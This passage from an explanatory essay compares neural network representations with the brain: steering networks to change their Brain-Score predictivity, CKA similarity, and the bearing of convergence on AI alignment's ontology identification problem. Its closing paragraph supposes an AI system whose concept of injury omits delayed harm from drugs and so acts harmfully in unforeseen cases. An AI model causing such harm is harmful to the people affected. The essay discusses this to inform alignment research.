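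The theorems of Yamins and Nayebi don't cover this case, because neither unit has a nonlinear effect. Braun and colleagues also found that this freedom is more limited in networks that have to keep working when their weights are noisy, because they must use more task-specific representations. In the example, suppose noise changes the weight on unit 1 from 1 to 1.1. Network P's output becomes $1.05x$, which is only slightly wrong. Network Q's becomes $1.05x+0.1z$, so a bright enough background could look like a face.

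### Steering a network's score

Huang and colleagues looked for the same freedom in large image classifiers. In one experiment, they used the output-preserving weight changes described earlier to try to change how well a network predicts IT.

They started with the top network on Brain-Score's neural leaderboard, a vision transformer with 86 million parameters, and used the recordings from 168 IT sites. The usual regression doesn't provide the gradients needed for steering, so they steered with a simpler one and measured the result with the standard score. The version steered downwards scored 0.618, and the one steered upwards scored 0.719. The network's top answer stayed the same on at least 94% of the pictures.

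For comparison, the scores of seven architectures spanned only 0.074. Huang and colleagues conclude that a network's score depends on which of many equivalent solutions training happened to find, as well as on its architecture, training task and data.

The range of about 0.10 comes from the same pictures and recording sites used for steering, so some of it may reflect quirks of those data. On pictures and sites not used for steering, the range was 0.039, about half the spread across architectures. The 0.039 figure is the better estimate of how much the network's general ability to predict IT changed, and it is still large for a network whose behaviour was nearly constant.

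If recognising objects required a network to have IT's features, there should have been little room to improve the match without improving recognition. There was some room, so even the top-scoring network had not learned the most brain-like solution available. However, the version steered downwards still scored 0.618. This could mean that the task does require a large part of the match, or that the regression finds a match in almost any network that can recognise the objects.

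It is also unclear what steering changed inside the network. The standard score depends on the relative strength of features, so steering might have raised it by amplifying existing features rather than adding new ones. Researchers could test this by scoring the original and steered networks with a regression that ignores the scale of each feature. If the difference in scores disappeared, the two networks would contain much the same information, with some features stronger in one than in the other.

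In another experiment, Huang and colleagues adjusted the weights of a smaller vision transformer to make its layers as different as possible from how they started. The weights changed by only 1.3%, and accuracy on ImageNet fell by less than one percentage point. By CKA, the altered network was less similar to the original than separately trained networks were, and even less similar than an untrained network. The drop in accuracy doesn't explain this, because random weight changes that lowered accuracy as much left the similarity above 0.98.

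Steering the small transformer towards a larger one also made the two networks more alike, raising their average CKA similarity from 0.78 to 0.96. The small network kept 96% of its original answers on the pictures used for steering, so the task allows trained networks to be more similar than they ordinarily are.

These results count against inferring from agreement between networks that the task has only one good representation. However, CKA can exaggerate the difference because a few features with very large variance can dominate the score. The researchers repeated the experiment with the nearest-neighbour measure that Huh and colleagues used. The altered network was again less similar to the original than any of the separately trained models were, though more similar than an untrained one. It also lost more accuracy than in the first experiment.

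Nobody appears to have combined the two experiments by measuring the IT scores of networks steered to be as different as possible from the original. This would help to estimate how often networks with quite different representations still get high scores, which is the number needed for the Bayesian calculation.

### Does ordinary training reach these solutions?

An unusual solution may exist even if normal training never finds it. Huang and colleagues found that ten separately trained memory networks had representations close to those of the original network, while the steered networks' representations were much further away. The separately trained vision models were also closer to the original than the steered versions.

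The steered solutions are stable, at least for the memory task. After another 8,000 steps of ordinary training, the steered networks settled close to where they had been and did not return towards the original. Ordinary training apparently stays at such a solution once there, but rarely reaches one from a random start.

The training method may explain this. Gradient descent, the usual method, repeatedly adjusts the weights in the direction that most reduces the error, and it tends to favour solutions with small weights and few dimensions. Network Q above needs extra weights to carry brightness into its hidden units, and these don't reduce its error, so training that favours small weights would tend to produce P.

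Network size matters too. In tests with small image classifiers, Huang and colleagues found that wider networks had a larger share of directions in which the weights could change while leaving the outputs almost unchanged. Adding categories reduced that share, as the contravariance principle predicts, but even the smallest network on the hardest task still had many such directions. Yet earlier work with recurrent networks found that larger ones learn more similar solutions. Larger networks could therefore have more possible solutions but learn a narrower range of them in training.

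Researchers comparing AI models with one another may not need to know whether the task or the training method causes the agreement between representations. Almost all the models we want to understand come from ordinary training. If ordinary training reliably leads to the same features, researchers can apply what they learn from one model to the next.

Why networks agree with each other matters a great deal when comparing them with the brain. If they agree because gradient descent tends to find certain solutions, we have no particular reason to expect brains to agree with them, because brains learn differently and evolution shaped their starting point. The networks' agreement would then make it more likely that another network shares their features, but not that IT does.

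Noise might still lead brains and networks to similar representations. Connections between neurons vary over time, so a brain might need representations that tolerate noisy weights. Braun and colleagues' result suggests that this need would favor task-specific features. Training might favor them in networks too, since it tends to find solutions where small changes in the weights have little effect. Brains and networks could then converge for a shared reason other than the difficulty of the task. Researchers could test this by training networks with different amounts of noise in their weights and checking whether those trained with more noise match the brain better.

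Later training could also move a model away from the solution that ordinary training found. If developers rewarded models for a high neural predictivity score, training could raise the score while barely changing what the model does, as Huang and colleagues did. The score would then be much weaker evidence that the model had learned the brain's features on its own.

### Finding human concepts in an AI system

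Convergence also matters for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. People state their goals using human concepts, such as "injury" or "consent", but an AI system trained on raw data may represent the world using other concepts. Someone who wants the system to avoid causing injury needs to know which part of its internal model, if any, corresponds to injury. Alignment researchers call the problem of finding this correspondence ontology identification. It would be much easier if the system's representations overlapped heavily with people's.

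A stronger claim, the natural abstractions hypothesis, is that the world itself breaks down into certain simple summaries that most intelligent systems will use. For example, knowing that something is a tree lets us infer a lot about it, so the concept might be useful to many kinds of system. If the hypothesis is true, human concepts should appear even in AI systems built very differently from today's. Ontology identification requires only that a particular system's concepts overlap with ours, whatever the reason.

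Neural predictivity is more useful as evidence for the weaker claim. It suggests that image models trained on everyday photographs share some features with the human visual system, and that language models share some with the brain areas that process language. It provides little evidence about very different systems, since the networks in these studies mostly learned by gradient descent from pictures and text that people had produced. In Raugel and colleagues' study, models trained on everyday photographs matched the brain better than models trained on satellite images, which also suggests that convergence depends on what a system has seen.

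Even for the weaker claim, a partial overlap may not include the concepts that matter. Networks widely share only a few dimensions with the brain, and many units in a layer may have no match in the recordings. A high score for ordinary pictures or sentences wouldn't show whether "injury" is among the shared features. Nobody has recorded brain responses to enough carefully varied examples of such a concept to separate it from whatever usually accompanies it.

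Two systems can also respond similarly to ordinary cases but differently to unusual ones, like the fur unit and the cat-shape neuron in the earlier example. An AI system might have a representation that matches people's idea of injury for bruises and broken bones but leaves out harm that a drug causes years later. If developers used that representation to specify what the system should avoid, they might not discover the gap until the system did something unlike any of the test examples.
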